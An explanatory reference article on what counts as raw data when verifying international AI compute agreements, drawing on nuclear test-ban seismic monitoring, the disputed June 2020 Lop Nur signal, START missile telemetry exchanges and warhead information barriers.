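# What Counts as Raw Data When Monitoring AI Training and Compute Use

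## What monitoring AI compute involves and what "raw" means

Monitoring AI compute means collecting and checking records of what specialised computer chips do when companies and governments build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Researchers use "compute" to mean both the chips and the amount of calculation they perform. They study monitoring mostly as a means of verification, which is checking whether parties to an agreement follow the rules they accepted. Arms control offers a rough model, in which states that watch for nuclear tests can all receive the same seismic recordings and analyse them with their own staff.

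Suppose two rival states agree to declare every training run (the long calculation that creates an AI model) that uses more than a set amount of computation. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a similar scheme, in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) calls the set amount a compute threshold and notes that an agreement can state it as a total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) or as a processing speed (FLOP/s). Each state wants to know whether the other is declaring every run above the threshold, without having to take a third party's word for it.

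Most of the monitoring proposals come from four reports. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a copy of the model in their memory, which inspectors could later match against the owner's account of how it trained that model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is in effect about how the United States and China could check each other. It surveys ways to locate chips, rule out large training runs on them and authenticate tests of finished models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six largely independent layers of verification: one built into the chips, two that rely on devices attached to them, and three that rely on people, such as whistleblowers. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues,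 2025) examines five families of agreement under deliberately pessimistic assumptions and proposes a neutral data centre, checked by both sides, for examining secret records. The technical papers call the company or state whose data centre is being monitored the Prover. Plainer terms are operator for that party and verifier for the party that checks it.

Satellite images show the rough scale of a data centre, as Harack and colleagues point out, but general-purpose hardware has many uses, so the images can't show what it is computing. Inspectors on site would find no physical traces that separate permitted from prohibited computation, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), whereas nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. The verifier therefore needs records from inside the site, which the operator has reasons to withhold. According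 to Harack's *AI Verification* (2026), the main reasons are that states fear rivals will find weaknesses in their industrial or military systems, and companies fear competitors will learn the insights behind their advantage.

### The machines and the records they produce

An AI chip is a processor, such as Nvidia's H100, that handles the arithmetic of AI efficiently. Baker and colleagues describe a layout in which a circuit board carries the chip and its memory, a server contains several boards, and connected servers form a cluster. A data centre houses the clusters. Their report uses "large-scale" only for work that occupies thousands of high-end chips over several months. A much lower threshold would include consumer hardware, since 100 high-end gaming processors have about the computing power of 33 H100s.

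A model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly as the model processes its training data. The weights of a large model do not fit in one chip's memory, so engineers split them across many chips, which have to keep exchanging results to stay synchronized. Inference is using a finished model to produce outputs. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment of training.

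MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language account of Scher and Thiergart's report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that most chips that perform inference can also train models. An operator's assurance that its chips only run finished models therefore needs evidence. The distinction between training and inference may also be becoming less useful, since developers may increasingly use inference to generate training data, as Baker and colleagues observe.

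Some arithmetic shows how much the records have to cover. Shavit takes an H100 to perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ per day. At that speed the 3.14 × 10²³ operations that went into GPT-3, an early large language model, would keep a single chip busy for some 3,640 days, or ten chips for a year. Now take an invented site with 10,000 such chips and an invented threshold of 10²⁵ operations:

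10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 8.64 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 11.6 days

Real chips run slower than their rated speed, so the actual time would be longer, but a forbidden run would still fit in a gap of a few weeks in the site's records. Scher and Thiergart therefore describe "compute accounting", in which the operator keeps a registry of what its chips did, the verifier checks the registry, and the operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

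A working site produces several kinds of record that could feed such an account:

- Chip telemetry, the measurements that a chip reports about its own operation, such as power, temperature and memory use.
- Power draw and other signals that an instrument can pick up outside the chip. Engineers call these side channels, because they are physical by-products of computation that carry information about it.
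- Network traffic, the data that chips and servers exchange.
- Training logs and cluster records, which show the settings and progress of a run and which machines worked on it.
- Checkpoints. Together with the training data, settings and code they make up a training transcript, from which somebody could repeat the run, at least approximately.

These records differ widely in how much they reveal. A tamper-detecting power meter or bandwidth monitor can authenticate its own measurements, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes, but not internal information about the computation. A checkpoint is at the other extreme, because anyone with a full copy of the final weights has the model. The files that give a verifier the best evidence are largely the ones the operator wants to keep secret.

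### Hashes and signatures

Nearly every proposal uses two cryptographic tools. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, called its digest. NIST, the United States standards agency, specifies hash algorithms that make it infeasible to recover the file from its digest and almost certain that any change to the file will change the digest. An operator can therefore give a verifier the digest of a log today and the log itself next year. The verifier can then recompute the digest to check whether anyone altered the log in between. A digest used this way is called a hash commitment.

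A digital signature ties a record to the holder of a private key. The holder uses the key to compute the signature from the record or its digest, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A chip or a meter can hold its own private key and sign each reading it produces.

An operator can also commit to many files at once, and the verifier can then pick a few for disclosure. Harack and colleagues argue that revealing a very small amount of private data can support reliable checks on a far larger set. The operator does not know in advance which files it will have to open, so any false file could be among those the verifier picks.

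Neither tool ensures that a record is true, however. An operator can commit to a forged log as easily as to a genuine one, and a working meter on the wrong cable will sign irrelevant readings. Signatures also depend on keeping the key secret. Scher and Thiergart warn that an attacker who extracted a chip's private key could use it to fake the chip's location.

### No record is wholly unprocessed

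Nobody can supply data that is literally raw, though that is the obvious thing for a suspicious state to demand. A digital power meter, for example, samples the current in a cable at intervals, rounds each sample to the nearest value its electronics can represent, and multiplies by a calibration factor to get watts. It can miss changes quicker than the sampling interval and differences smaller than the rounding step. Sampling, rounding and calibration are all processing steps, as are the filtering, averaging, hashing or classifying that may follow.

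Scientists who work with satellite instruments have long had to be explicit about what "raw" means. NASA's *Data Processing Levels* sorts data from the agency's Earth-observing satellites into levels 0 to 4. Level 0 is the raw data at full instrument resolution, but NASA has already reconstructed it from the transmission and removed duplicates, headers and other communications artifacts. Level 1A adds time references and supporting information, which can include calibration coefficients. Level 1B converts the data into instrument units. Level 2 holds quantities derived from the measurements, such as ground elevation. Level 3 places them on a uniform grid in space and time, and Level 4 contains model output or the results of further analysis.

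TERRA-REF's *Data Product Creation*, which adapts the NASA scheme to crop research, states that a user can fully recover Level 0 from Level 1A but not from Level 1B. Level 1A attaches the calibration coefficients to the data, which loses no information, while Level 1B delivers only the converted values. A recipient who doubts the calibration can therefore substitute its own with Level 1A data, but not with Level 1B data alone.

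NASA's levels rank satellite data by how much processing they have undergone. Which level to share is mostly a matter of convenience among scientists who trust the agency that runs the satellite, but between rivals it determines who gets to interpret the evidence. A verifier cares less about the amount of processing than about which explanations it can no longer test as a result.

### Three tests for a raw record

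The working definition of "raw" is therefore this reference's own. A record is raw for a given question if it passes three tests:

1. Every processing step between the physical signal and the record is known and fixed.
2. The record still lets the recipient test rival explanations of it.
3. The recipient can check the record's origin and completeness.

The first test allows processing, but only if the operator has no discretion over it. If a meter always averages over one second, the recipient can account for that. But if the operator can choose the averaging period after seeing the data, it can choose one that hides a suspicious pattern.

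For the second, suppose an operator attributes a busy month to inference for its customers, but the verifier suspects undeclared training. A record allows independent analysis, and so passes, if the two activities would leave different marks in it and the verifier can look for those marks with its own people, software and hypotheses. A signed statement that the month's work was inference fails, even if its author is honest.

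Signatures help with the third test by establishing where data came from. Completeness is harder to establish because the verifier has to confirm that nothing was left out. Harack and colleagues explain that an operator can easily show that a declared activity took place, but it is difficult to show that no other activity did. Their partial remedy relies on the fact that chips are finite. The more chip time the declared work accounts for, the less remains for hidden work, provided that the verifier knows about all the chips.

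The words "for a given question" also matter, because the same record can be raw for one question and not for another. A signed series of hourly power averages may be raw for the question of whether a site stood idle in March, but not for a question about what happened within a particular hour. An operator might therefore be able to remove secrets from a record and still hand over data that is raw for the question in dispute. An absolute standard of rawness would rule this out.

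### Four levels of record

Whatever its subject, a record reaches the verifier at one of four levels.

| Level | What the recipient gets | Example | What it can still dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Physical signal | Access to the phenomenon itself, with its own instrument | The current in a supply cable | Everything, including the instrument |
| 2. Signed sensor readings | The full digitised output of a device, with the device's signature | Every reading from a sealed power meter | Any interpretation of the readings |
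| 3. Reduced record | A filtered, averaged or selected version of the readings | Daily totals of energy or chip-hours | Only explanations that the reduction has not erased |
| 4. Verdict | A conclusion | "No run above the threshold" | Nothing in the underlying data |

Some records are digital from the start, and for these the definitions of the levels have to be extended slightly. With model weights, the first level is the contents of the chip's memory, and the second includes a complete copy signed by the chip. Readings at the second level will often pass all three tests, if the recipient has good reason to trust the device and to believe that no readings are missing. A reduced record may pass the tests for some questions but not others, while a verdict always fails the second test.

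It fails even when there are excellent reasons to believe it. Harack describes techniques that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the right program ran on the right data, while revealing only the result. This is much better than a bare assurance, but the recipient cannot put a new question to the data unless the owner agrees to another run, and it has to assume that the hardware and software protecting the exchange are sound. Any person, organisation, device or program whose work the recipient must trust because it cannot check it is a trusted intermediary.

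Verdicts appeal to operators because they can reveal very little. Baker and colleagues note that a compliance test could release as little as one bit, a yes or a no, whereas a large model's weights or a full dataset may run to terabytes. More output would make the result clearer but leak more information, and a few kilobytes might already be enough to reveal an algorithm or a small amount of training data.

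A hash commitment can accompany a record at any of the four levels and does not change the record's level. If the record is a physical signal, an instrument must digitise it first. A verifier with the digest of a year's power readings can later confirm that the readings are unchanged, but it cannot analyse them until the operator discloses them.

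## Seismic waveforms under the nuclear test ban

Rival states already exchange signed sensor readings, the second of these four levels, to watch for nuclear tests. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. Its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, collects recordings from around the world and passes them to the states that signed the treaty. The treaty has 187 signatories and 178 ratifications (CTBTO, 2026). It is not yet in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it, including China and the United States, have not done so, but the CTBTO runs the monitoring network anyway.

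*CTBTO* (Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues, 2012), a handbook chapter written mostly by people who worked for the treaty organisation, describes a planned network of 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations. Other stations detect sound in the oceans and the atmosphere or sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The seismic stations matter most for detecting a secret test, since a state that wanted to hide one would most likely conduct it underground. These stations produce waveforms, which are records of how the ground at one spot moved over time.

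### From the ground to national data centres

At a primary station, a seismometer in a borehole or vault converts the ground's motion into an electrical signal. A recorder samples that signal 40 or more times a second at most stations and attaches a time accurate to 10 milliseconds. According to Coyne and colleagues, the equipment must also respond evenly to vibrations between 0.02 and 16 cycles per second and be calibrated to within 5% in amplitude. The record may miss faster vibrations, but a common specification fixes all these processing steps in advance, as the first test for a raw record requires.

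More than half of the primary stations are arrays, groups of seismometers spread over up to 60 kilometres. A wave reaches each seismometer at a slightly different time. Software can align the recordings and add them up, which strengthens the wave relative to the noise. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, puts the ideal gain from 16 sensors at a factor of four, the square root of their number. Adding the recordings also reduces the data, because nobody can recover the individual traces from the sum. But the station transmits each sensor's channel separately, so a recipient can combine them differently, for example to aim the array at another suspected source.

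The station signs the data from each channel with a private key held in a tamper-resistant device on site. In the newer of two transmission formats, the station also signs each complete package of data and numbers the packages in sequence, so the recipient can tell whether one is missing. The station also sends messages showing whether its clock is synchronised and whether someone has opened the vault. These features largely satisfy the third test for a raw record, which concerns origin and completeness. Recipients still have to trust the CTBTO to some extent, because it issues and manages the keys.

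Some stations send their data straight to Vienna by satellite. Other data pass through a central point where a country collects them from several stations, and the signatures protect them against changes along the way. Primary stations must deliver at least 98% of the expected data, with 97% arriving within five minutes. Auxiliary stations transmit only on request. When the primary network detects an event, the centre in Vienna requests recordings from auxiliary stations within 30 degrees (about 3,300 kilometres) of the estimated location and from others that probably picked it up. If the primary network misses a signal, the centre makes no request, so auxiliary recordings of it may never reach Vienna.

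The International Data Centre, the CTBTO's processing hub, then distributes the data to signatories in both raw and analysed form. CTBTO's *International Data Centre* explains that states can set up national data centres to receive and examine the data. These are usually earthquake institutes or radiation monitoring agencies. A state that lacks the staff or equipment can get training and a software package called "NDC in a box". It would then be checking the CTBTO's work partly with the CTBTO's own tools, though it could use its own software instead.

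### What the event lists leave out

More than 30 gigabytes of data a day travel from the stations to Vienna and from Vienna to the member states. CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis* points out that most states want quick answers rather than gigabytes of data. The centre therefore also reduces the waveforms to lists of events.

Software first examines each station's data separately. It marks gaps, spikes and other faults, repairs some of them and excludes the rest. It then filters the data and compares the average signal strength in a short time window with the average in a long one. If the ratio exceeds a preset threshold, the software records a detection with its time, size and direction. A signal below the threshold remains only in the waveform data. Coyne and colleagues give thresholds between 3.5 and 6 for a typical station with a single three-directional instrument, depending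 on the frequency band.

Next, the software groups detections from different stations by event and issues three successive Standard Event Lists (SEL1 to SEL3). Analysts review every event on SEL3, discarding false events, correcting locations, separating events that the software merged and searching for events that it missed. The results go into the Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB), and automatic screening then removes events that appear to be natural.

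| Record | Target time | Source | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waveforms | 5 minutes | Primary stations | Motion outside the instruments' range |
| SEL1 | 1 hour | Software, using primary seismic and hydroacoustic (underwater sound) stations | Signals below the detection threshold, and detections that the software cannot assign to an event |
| SEL2 | 4 hours | Software, adding auxiliary seismic and infrasound (low-frequency sound) stations | As above |
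| SEL3 | 6 hours | Software, adding late data | As above |
| REB | 10 days (2 days once the treaty is in force) | Analysts | Events that too few primary stations recorded |
| Screened bulletin | After the REB | Software | Events that appear natural |

The CTBTO has changed these deadlines over the years. In 2008, the three automatic lists took two, six and twelve hours, according to the CTBTO's *Data Processing at the International Data Centre*.

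An event enters a list only if the recordings of it carry enough weight. Coyne and colleagues explain the scoring. The first wave to reach a primary array counts 1.0 for its arrival time, 0.4 for its direction and 0.4 for its slowness, a measure of how the wave sweeps across the array. That makes 1.8 per array. The automatic lists require 3.55 and the REB requires 4.6:

- one array: 1.8, too little for any list
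- two arrays: 3.6, enough for the automatic lists
- three arrays: 5.4, enough for the REB

Later waves from the same event can add to the score, but recordings from auxiliary seismic stations do not. In practice, an event needs at least two primary stations for the automatic lists and three for the REB. The rule excludes many false events, along with real ones that were too small or too remote for three stations to record.

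*25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO* (Qorbani, Wang and colleagues) counts 1,270,000 SEL3 events between June 1999 and May 2023. Analysts saved about 945,000 events in an intermediate list, the Late Event Bulletin, and about 760,000 of these qualified for the main bulletin, the REB. The remaining 185,000 or so, a fifth of the events analysts saved, are still available to authorised users in signatory states through the Late Event Bulletin. For events that no list contains, these users have only the waveforms.

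There are probably a great many of those. Kitov estimates that only about 60% of REB events came from SEL3 entries, so analysts and other procedures had to find the rest. He also reports that when the centre's analysts reviewed the results of a more sensitive detection method, they added 50% to 70% more events that met the bulletin's criteria. Staffing is part of the problem. Qorbani and colleagues say that at least a fifth of the workload exceeds the analysis unit's capacity, so the unit often needs outside help.

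The CTBTO does not declare in any of these lists that a state has tested a nuclear weapon. It leaves the final judgement on a suspicious event to its members and gives them the means to make it. Under the treaty, every member is to have access to all data, "both raw and processed", and to the centre's processing techniques. A member can also ask the centre to install the member's own software and to compute measurements that the standard procedures omit. If a member instead asks the centre's experts to help identify an event, every other member can see the result.

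### A disputed signal from June 2020

The waveforms became important in a dispute over an event in north-western China in June 2020. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US undersecretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that he also accused China of hiding its tests through decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less energy reaches the surrounding rock. China called the accusation "completely groundless".

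Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, seemed at first to contradict DiNanno. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) quotes his statement of 6 February that the CTBTO's network had detected no event with the characteristics of a nuclear test on the day of the alleged test, and that later detailed analysis had not changed this. On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, gave a time of 09:18 GMT and a magnitude of about 2.75. The recording came from PS23, a CTBTO station that Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) places in Kazakhstan. Floyd then confirmed that the network had detected two very small seismic events at that time, 12 seconds apart. He said that the network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and that these events were too far below that level for anyone to determine their cause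 with confidence from these data alone.

Floyd's statements are compatible, since the earlier one covered only events that looked like a nuclear test. But a state that had only the bulletin could not have investigated the American claim. Kitov found only one REB event between 21 and 23 June in a wide area around Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. It occurred 80 minutes after the disputed signals and about 400 kilometres from the coordinates the CTBTO gave for them. The bulletin does not include the disputed signals, which were still in the waveforms more than five years later.

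NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, used the waveforms to make its own assessment, and Liang quotes its findings of 19 February. NORSAR identified a small signal at 09:18 from the region of Lop Nur but could not determine the exact location. It then compared compressional (P) waves, which push and pull the rock along their path, with shear (S) waves, which move it from side to side. Explosions tend to produce large P-waves and small S-waves, while earthquakes usually do the opposite. The CTBTO illustrates this with recordings from one station in South Korea, which show clearly different traces for North Korea's 2006 nuclear test and a 2002 earthquake in the same region.

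The 2020 signal had strong P-waves relative to its S-waves, as an explosion would. But NORSAR cautioned that an earthquake can produce the same pattern, especially when analysts have only one good station. Earthquakes radiate energy unevenly, so a single station may lie in a direction that receives mostly P-waves, and analysts would need recordings from other directions to detect this. NORSAR concluded that it "cannot confirm or refute" the allegation.

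SWP, a German research institute, interprets the same evidence with more confidence. Its *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026) describes the signals as two explosions beneath the test site and argues that they match neither natural earthquakes nor typical mining blasts. It attributes the second signal to the underground cavity collapsing after the test.

The published coordinates fit the collapse theory badly. JIIA, a Japanese institute, observes that they lie well over a hundred kilometres from the test site. They are also about 59 kilometres apart, whereas a cavity collapses where the explosion was. The CTBTO's locations could easily be wrong by tens of kilometres for signals this weak, in which case the collapse theory could still be right. But the same uncertainty makes it hard to say that the source was beneath the test site.

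SWP's argument about the size of the explosion has a similar weakness. The US State Department estimated a yield equivalent to 10 tons of TNT. Decoupling in rock can reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, a range that Liang traces to a 2012 report by the US National Academy of Sciences. SWP multiplies the two and gets 200 to 400 tons, which would be too much for the conventional and subcritical experiments that the treaty permits. But the multiplication is valid only if China decoupled the explosion in a cavity, and the main reason to think it did is the suspicion that it was hiding a nuclear test. Without that assumption, the estimate stays at 10 tons, which conventional explosives could also produce. SWP accepts that the evidence is inconclusive.

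Kitov, who also co-wrote the CTBTO handbook chapter, instead searched the network's waveforms for events that the standard software had missed. He used waveform cross-correlation, which compares the shapes of signals in the data with templates taken from recordings of past events. It can find much weaker signals than the standard detector. With 76 templates he found 30 candidate events over the three days, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 occurred between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m., which he takes as a hint that most were mining or other industrial activity.

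The search is inconclusive. Software generated the candidates, analysts would still have to review them, and Kitov does not connect any of them with the signals at 09:18. He also took his templates from the REB. The CTBTO has issued bulletins only since 1999, after China's last acknowledged test in 1996, so none of the templates can be a Chinese nuclear explosion. His search would be more likely to find events that resemble the region's earthquakes and mine blasts. Somebody with recordings of the old tests could use them as templates in the same method, and Liang cites a 2020 report suggesting that this might reveal explosions of a few tons at known test sites.

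Analysts have found larger events at Lop Nur easier to identify. Fyen and Ringdal (1993) identified China's October 1993 test using data from NORESS, an array in Norway, by comparing the waves that travel along the Earth's surface with those that pass through its interior. An explosion generates weaker surface waves than an earthquake of similar strength. The method did not work for a small aftershock in the same region, because vibrations from the main earthquake were still masking its surface waves an hour later. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) reports that the waveforms of a magnitude 4.8 event near the site resembled those of earlier earthquakes more than those of past nuclear tests.

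The June 2020 signal was far smaller than those from earlier tests at Lop Nur. Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026) gives magnitudes between 4.9 and 6.5 for ten tests there in the 1990s. Each whole step of magnitude is a tenfold change in amplitude, so even the weakest of these tests would have moved the ground roughly 140 times as much as the disputed event did.

The waveforms therefore let the parties agree that something small happened at 09:18, but could not establish what it was. More evidence would have to come from other sources. Rodgers and Bermudez examine satellite images of the site in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*. SWP suggests that the United States could release more information, although it may want to protect its intelligence sources. The treaty also provides for on-site inspections, but only once it is in force.

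### Why states can share waveforms

Seismic waves from an underground nuclear test travel beyond the testing state's borders, and it cannot stop them. The station in Kazakhstan is more than 700 kilometres from Lop Nur and outside China's control. Fyen and Ringdal could identify the 1993 test from Norway. A testing state would therefore gain relatively little by refusing to share recordings from its own stations, at least if the explosion was large.

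Many stations also record the same event. Kitov notes that in the network's final configuration at least three primary stations should lie within 20 degrees (about 2,200 kilometres) of any point on the continents. National networks add recordings outside the CTBTO's control. If a host fed false data into its own station, a digital signature would not reveal the deception, but the data would conflict with recordings from elsewhere on the time, direction or strength of the waves.

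A waveform reveals little that a host needs to keep secret. Analysts can use it to estimate when and where an event happened, how large it was and whether it resembled an explosion. They cannot learn a weapon's design from it, and yield is hard to estimate because the result depends on local geology and groundwater. The CTBTO acknowledges that waveforms cannot reliably show whether an explosion was nuclear, which is why it also looks for radioactive debris. Waveforms do disclose some unrelated activity, such as a mine's blasting schedule, but states evidently tolerate this.

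AI data centres offer much less favourable conditions for monitoring. An operator controls both the computation and most of the places where anyone could measure it, and no network of foreign stations holds a second copy of the operator's logs.

### Limits on access and control

Waveforms are shared widely, but with conditions. They go mainly to authorised users, whom each signatory designates. The International Seismological Centre includes the REB's events in its free public bulletin, and scientists can apply to the CTBTO for waveforms through a separate platform. An outside researcher who wants to test a government's claim therefore needs permission that a national data centre already has.

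The treaty also has a confidentiality clause, which protects information about civil and military activities and facilities that the CTBTO obtains during verification. The duty to make information available to all members is subject to this clause, and members who receive data from the network are responsible for using them in line with it. The clause has not prevented the CTBTO from distributing waveforms, but it gives states grounds to object if a measurement exposes something unrelated to testing.

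Another limit is that host states control the equipment. The network is under the CTBTO's authority, but each host state owns and operates the stations it is responsible for, and must let the CTBTO check the equipment and communication links. A host could still interrupt transmission. The gap would be obvious in Vienna, but nobody could reconstruct the missing waveform from the signatures on the rest of the data.

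If one station's data were missing after a large explosion, other stations would fill most of the gap. They would help less with a small event, because fewer stations record it well. The evidence from June 2020 was limited enough that NORSAR cautioned about relying on a single good station. If the station in Kazakhstan had been out of service that morning, outside analysts might have had almost nothing to examine.

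The same treaty restricts data collection much more when inspectors visit a site. They may look only for facts relevant to a suspected explosion, in an area of at most 1,000 square kilometres. The inspected state can take measures to protect its national security and unrelated confidential information, but not to conceal a violation. The state also sees the draft report and has 48 hours to identify data that it considers irrelevant and wants to keep inside the CTBTO. The head of the organisation must accept the state's changes wherever possible. Even states willing to share every waveform therefore insist on filtering what inspectors collect at close range. For measurements of nuclear warheads, they also restrict what the radiation instrument displays.

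## Missile telemetry and warhead measurements

In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other recordings of almost everything their long-range missiles transmitted during test flights. The recordings contained measurements made inside the weapon, so they were far more sensitive than seismic waveforms. According to the US State Department's *New START Treaty and Telemetry* (2010), a missile under test takes measurements such as its acceleration, temperatures and stage separation times, and broadcasts them to receivers on land and at sea. The testing state uses this telemetry to judge how well the missile performed.

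The 1991 START treaty limited what missiles could carry as well as how many each side had. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* explains that telemetry helps the other side's analysts estimate a missile's throw-weight, roughly the weight it can send towards a target. Telemetry also shows how many times the missile manoeuvred to release a re-entry vehicle, the shell that protects a warhead on its way down. The parties used the number of releases to help decide how many warheads to count for every missile of that type.

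### Keeping the broadcast open

Each side could already pick up the other's broadcasts. The National Reconnaissance Office runs American spy satellites. Its memo *Telemetry Signal Parameters* (1990) recommended that the Soviets at least keep their existing signal power and parameters, so that the satellites could go on collecting the broadcasts. It treated an exchange of tapes as an enhancement.

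A tester could defeat this kind of listening by encrypting the telemetry. An earlier treaty, SALT II of 1979, banned deliberately denying telemetry when this would impede verification. But according to the Congressional Research Service, SALT II did not specify which data were needed for verification, so the tester decided what it could encrypt.

START removed most of that discretion. According to an official US analysis of the treaty, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the tester had to make measurements on every flight and broadcast all of them. The tester could not encrypt or jam the signal, beam it so narrowly that only a few places could receive it, or store the data on board for later recovery instead of broadcasting them.

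Each state could still keep a property of its missile out of the broadcast by not measuring it, but then its own engineers would not have the data either.

The rules were looser for the front of the missile, which carries the warheads. A state could encrypt or store measurements from this section on up to eleven flights a year. States had a practical reason to store measurements, since hot, electrically charged gas surrounds a re-entry vehicle during part of its descent and blocks radio signals. The treaty prohibited states from sending data about the rocket stages through the re-entry vehicle's transmitter, where they could have hidden it.

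### Tapes and the key to reading them

The *Protocol on Telemetric Information* (Federation of American Scientists' copy) required the tester to hand over tapes of the whole broadcast within 65 days of a flight. The tester had to identify any gaps and explain them where possible. If the recipient found a tape incomplete or unreadable, the tester had 30 days to send an explanation or a new copy. Each state could also acquire the other's playback equipment and get training in its use.

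A tape contains a long string of ones and zeros. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information* explains that engineers usually group these bits into words and the words into frames, with a special bit pattern marking where a frame begins or ends. A recipient who doesn't know the length of a word can't tell where one measurement stops and the next starts.

Even with the right boundaries, a word can have several meanings. Take the eight bits 10000011:

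- as an ordinary binary number: 131
- with the bits in the opposite order: 193
- if the first bit is a minus sign: −3
- in two's complement, the usual way for computers to store negative numbers: −125

START therefore required "interpretive data" along with the tapes. The tester had to give the number of bits per word, words per frame and frames per second, the location of each measurement, the order of the bits, the treatment of negative values and any compression. The recipient would then know that a value was 131, for example, but would still need to know what the missile had measured and in what units. If the word recorded acceleration in steps of 0.5 metres per second squared, 131 would mean 65.5 metres per second squared, or nearly seven times the acceleration of gravity.

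The treaty required this last part of the key only for acceleration, the separation times of the stages, and the release of re-entry vehicles. For other measurements from the rocket stages, the tester had to label each one but not say what it measured, so the recipient could extract the numbers without being told whether they were temperatures or pressures. For broadcasts from the re-entry vehicle, the tester did not even have to explain the format. The two states exchanged nearly complete recordings but protected many of their secrets by withholding parts of the key.

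START also required a finished result, a profile of the missile's acceleration with at least five values per second and a precision better than 0.1 metres per second squared. The recipient could normally check this profile by calculating its own from the tape. It could also compare the tape with its own recording of the broadcast, which made forgery risky. For checking throw-weight and warhead numbers under the treaty, the tapes therefore came close to passing all three tests for a raw record.

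The exchange supports the idea that a recording is of little use without the key to its format, although analysts may be able to work out parts of the format themselves. American agencies presumably did so, because they valued Soviet broadcasts before they had any right to the key. This takes years of practice on similar signals, and encryption prevents it. An AI developer could make a log similarly hard to use by replacing the column names with codes.

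Independent analysis was also limited to the two governments. Under the rules in the US State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*, neither state could publish the other's tapes or interpretive data without the other's agreement. No outside institute could have checked a disputed claim about a missile the way NORSAR did for the seismic signal of June 2020.

### How New START narrowed the exchange

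START expired in December 2009, and its successor, New START, entered into force in February 2011. The Congressional Research Service reports that Russia strongly resisted another full exchange of telemetry. Russia was developing new missiles while the United States only occasionally tested old ones, so Russia would have revealed more. The compromise allowed both countries to encrypt telemetry on most flights and required them to share it from only a few.

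The new rules are in the treaty's telemetry annex, which the US Department of Defense publishes. The two sides settled the details of these rules in an agreement by the Bilateral Consultative Commission (2012).

| | START | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | All tests | An agreed number, at most five a year |
| Encryption | Banned, except for some data from the front section | Banned only on flights that the tester might share |
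| Part of the flight | All of it | From first-stage ignition to the command that separates the payload |
| Re-entry vehicle data | On the tapes, mostly without a key | None |
| Format of words and frames | Yes | Yes |
| Names of measurements | Acceleration, stage separation, re-entry vehicle release | The separation command only |
| Conversion to physical units | For the same measurements | Not required |
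| Acceleration profile | Yes | No |

A recipient under New START could still turn the recording back into the numbers the missile had produced, but it had to work out what most of them meant. An analyst might recognise acceleration, for instance, because it tends to rise as a stage burns its fuel and drops sharply when the engine stops. The scale would remain uncertain unless the analyst could compare the numbers with radar tracking of the same flight.

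The country that tested the missiles also chose which flights to share data from. An opinion piece in The Daily Signal complained that the two sides had agreed to only one exchange a year, and predicted that Russia would share data from tests of ageing missiles but not of new ones. Such a selection would be incomplete, however well each tape was documented.

The State Department replied that New START did not depend on telemetry. The treaty did not limit throw-weight or the development of new missile types, so neither side needed the recordings to check compliance, and sharing them had become a gesture of openness. An AI agreement could also need fewer sensitive records if it limited only what the parties can check by other means, but it would then leave the rest unregulated.

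### Why a warhead's radiation is secret

States have been much less willing to share measurements of warheads. Each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a gamma-ray spectrum (a count of the rays at each energy) shows which isotopes an object contains. An inspector could use one to check that a container holds weapons-grade plutonium, which has a low proportion of plutonium-240.

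The same spectrum would also reveal much about the warhead's design. Materials absorb low-energy gamma rays more strongly than high-energy ones, so the relative heights of the peaks depend on what surrounds the plutonium and how thick that material is. Neutron measurements can help analysts estimate the amount of plutonium. An inspector with the full data could start to reconstruct the design, and removing a few peaks would not reliably prevent this, since the remaining ones depend on the same materials.

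The usual proposal is an information barrier, a sealed device that measures the full spectrum but displays only whether the object passed. Suppose the two sides agree that a warhead must contain less than one atom of plutonium-240 for every ten of plutonium-239. The device measures the ratio and turns on a green light if it is below the limit or a red light if it isn't.

| Part | What it does | What the inspector must trust | What the host must trust |
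|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Turns gamma rays into electrical pulses | The pulses come from the object on show | Nobody has tapped the cable |
| Processor | Sorts the pulses by energy and calculates the ratio | No hidden program passes a fake | It neither transmits the spectrum nor keeps a copy that could leave the site |
| Threshold | Compares the ratio with the limit | The device applies the agreed limit | The inspector cannot alter the limit |
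| Display | Turns on a green or a red light | The light follows the result | The light carries no other signal |

The threshold matters to the host because an inspector who could change it and repeat the measurement could estimate the secret ratio from yes-or-no answers alone. Each measurement would halve the range of possible ratios, so ten would narrow it about a thousandfold.

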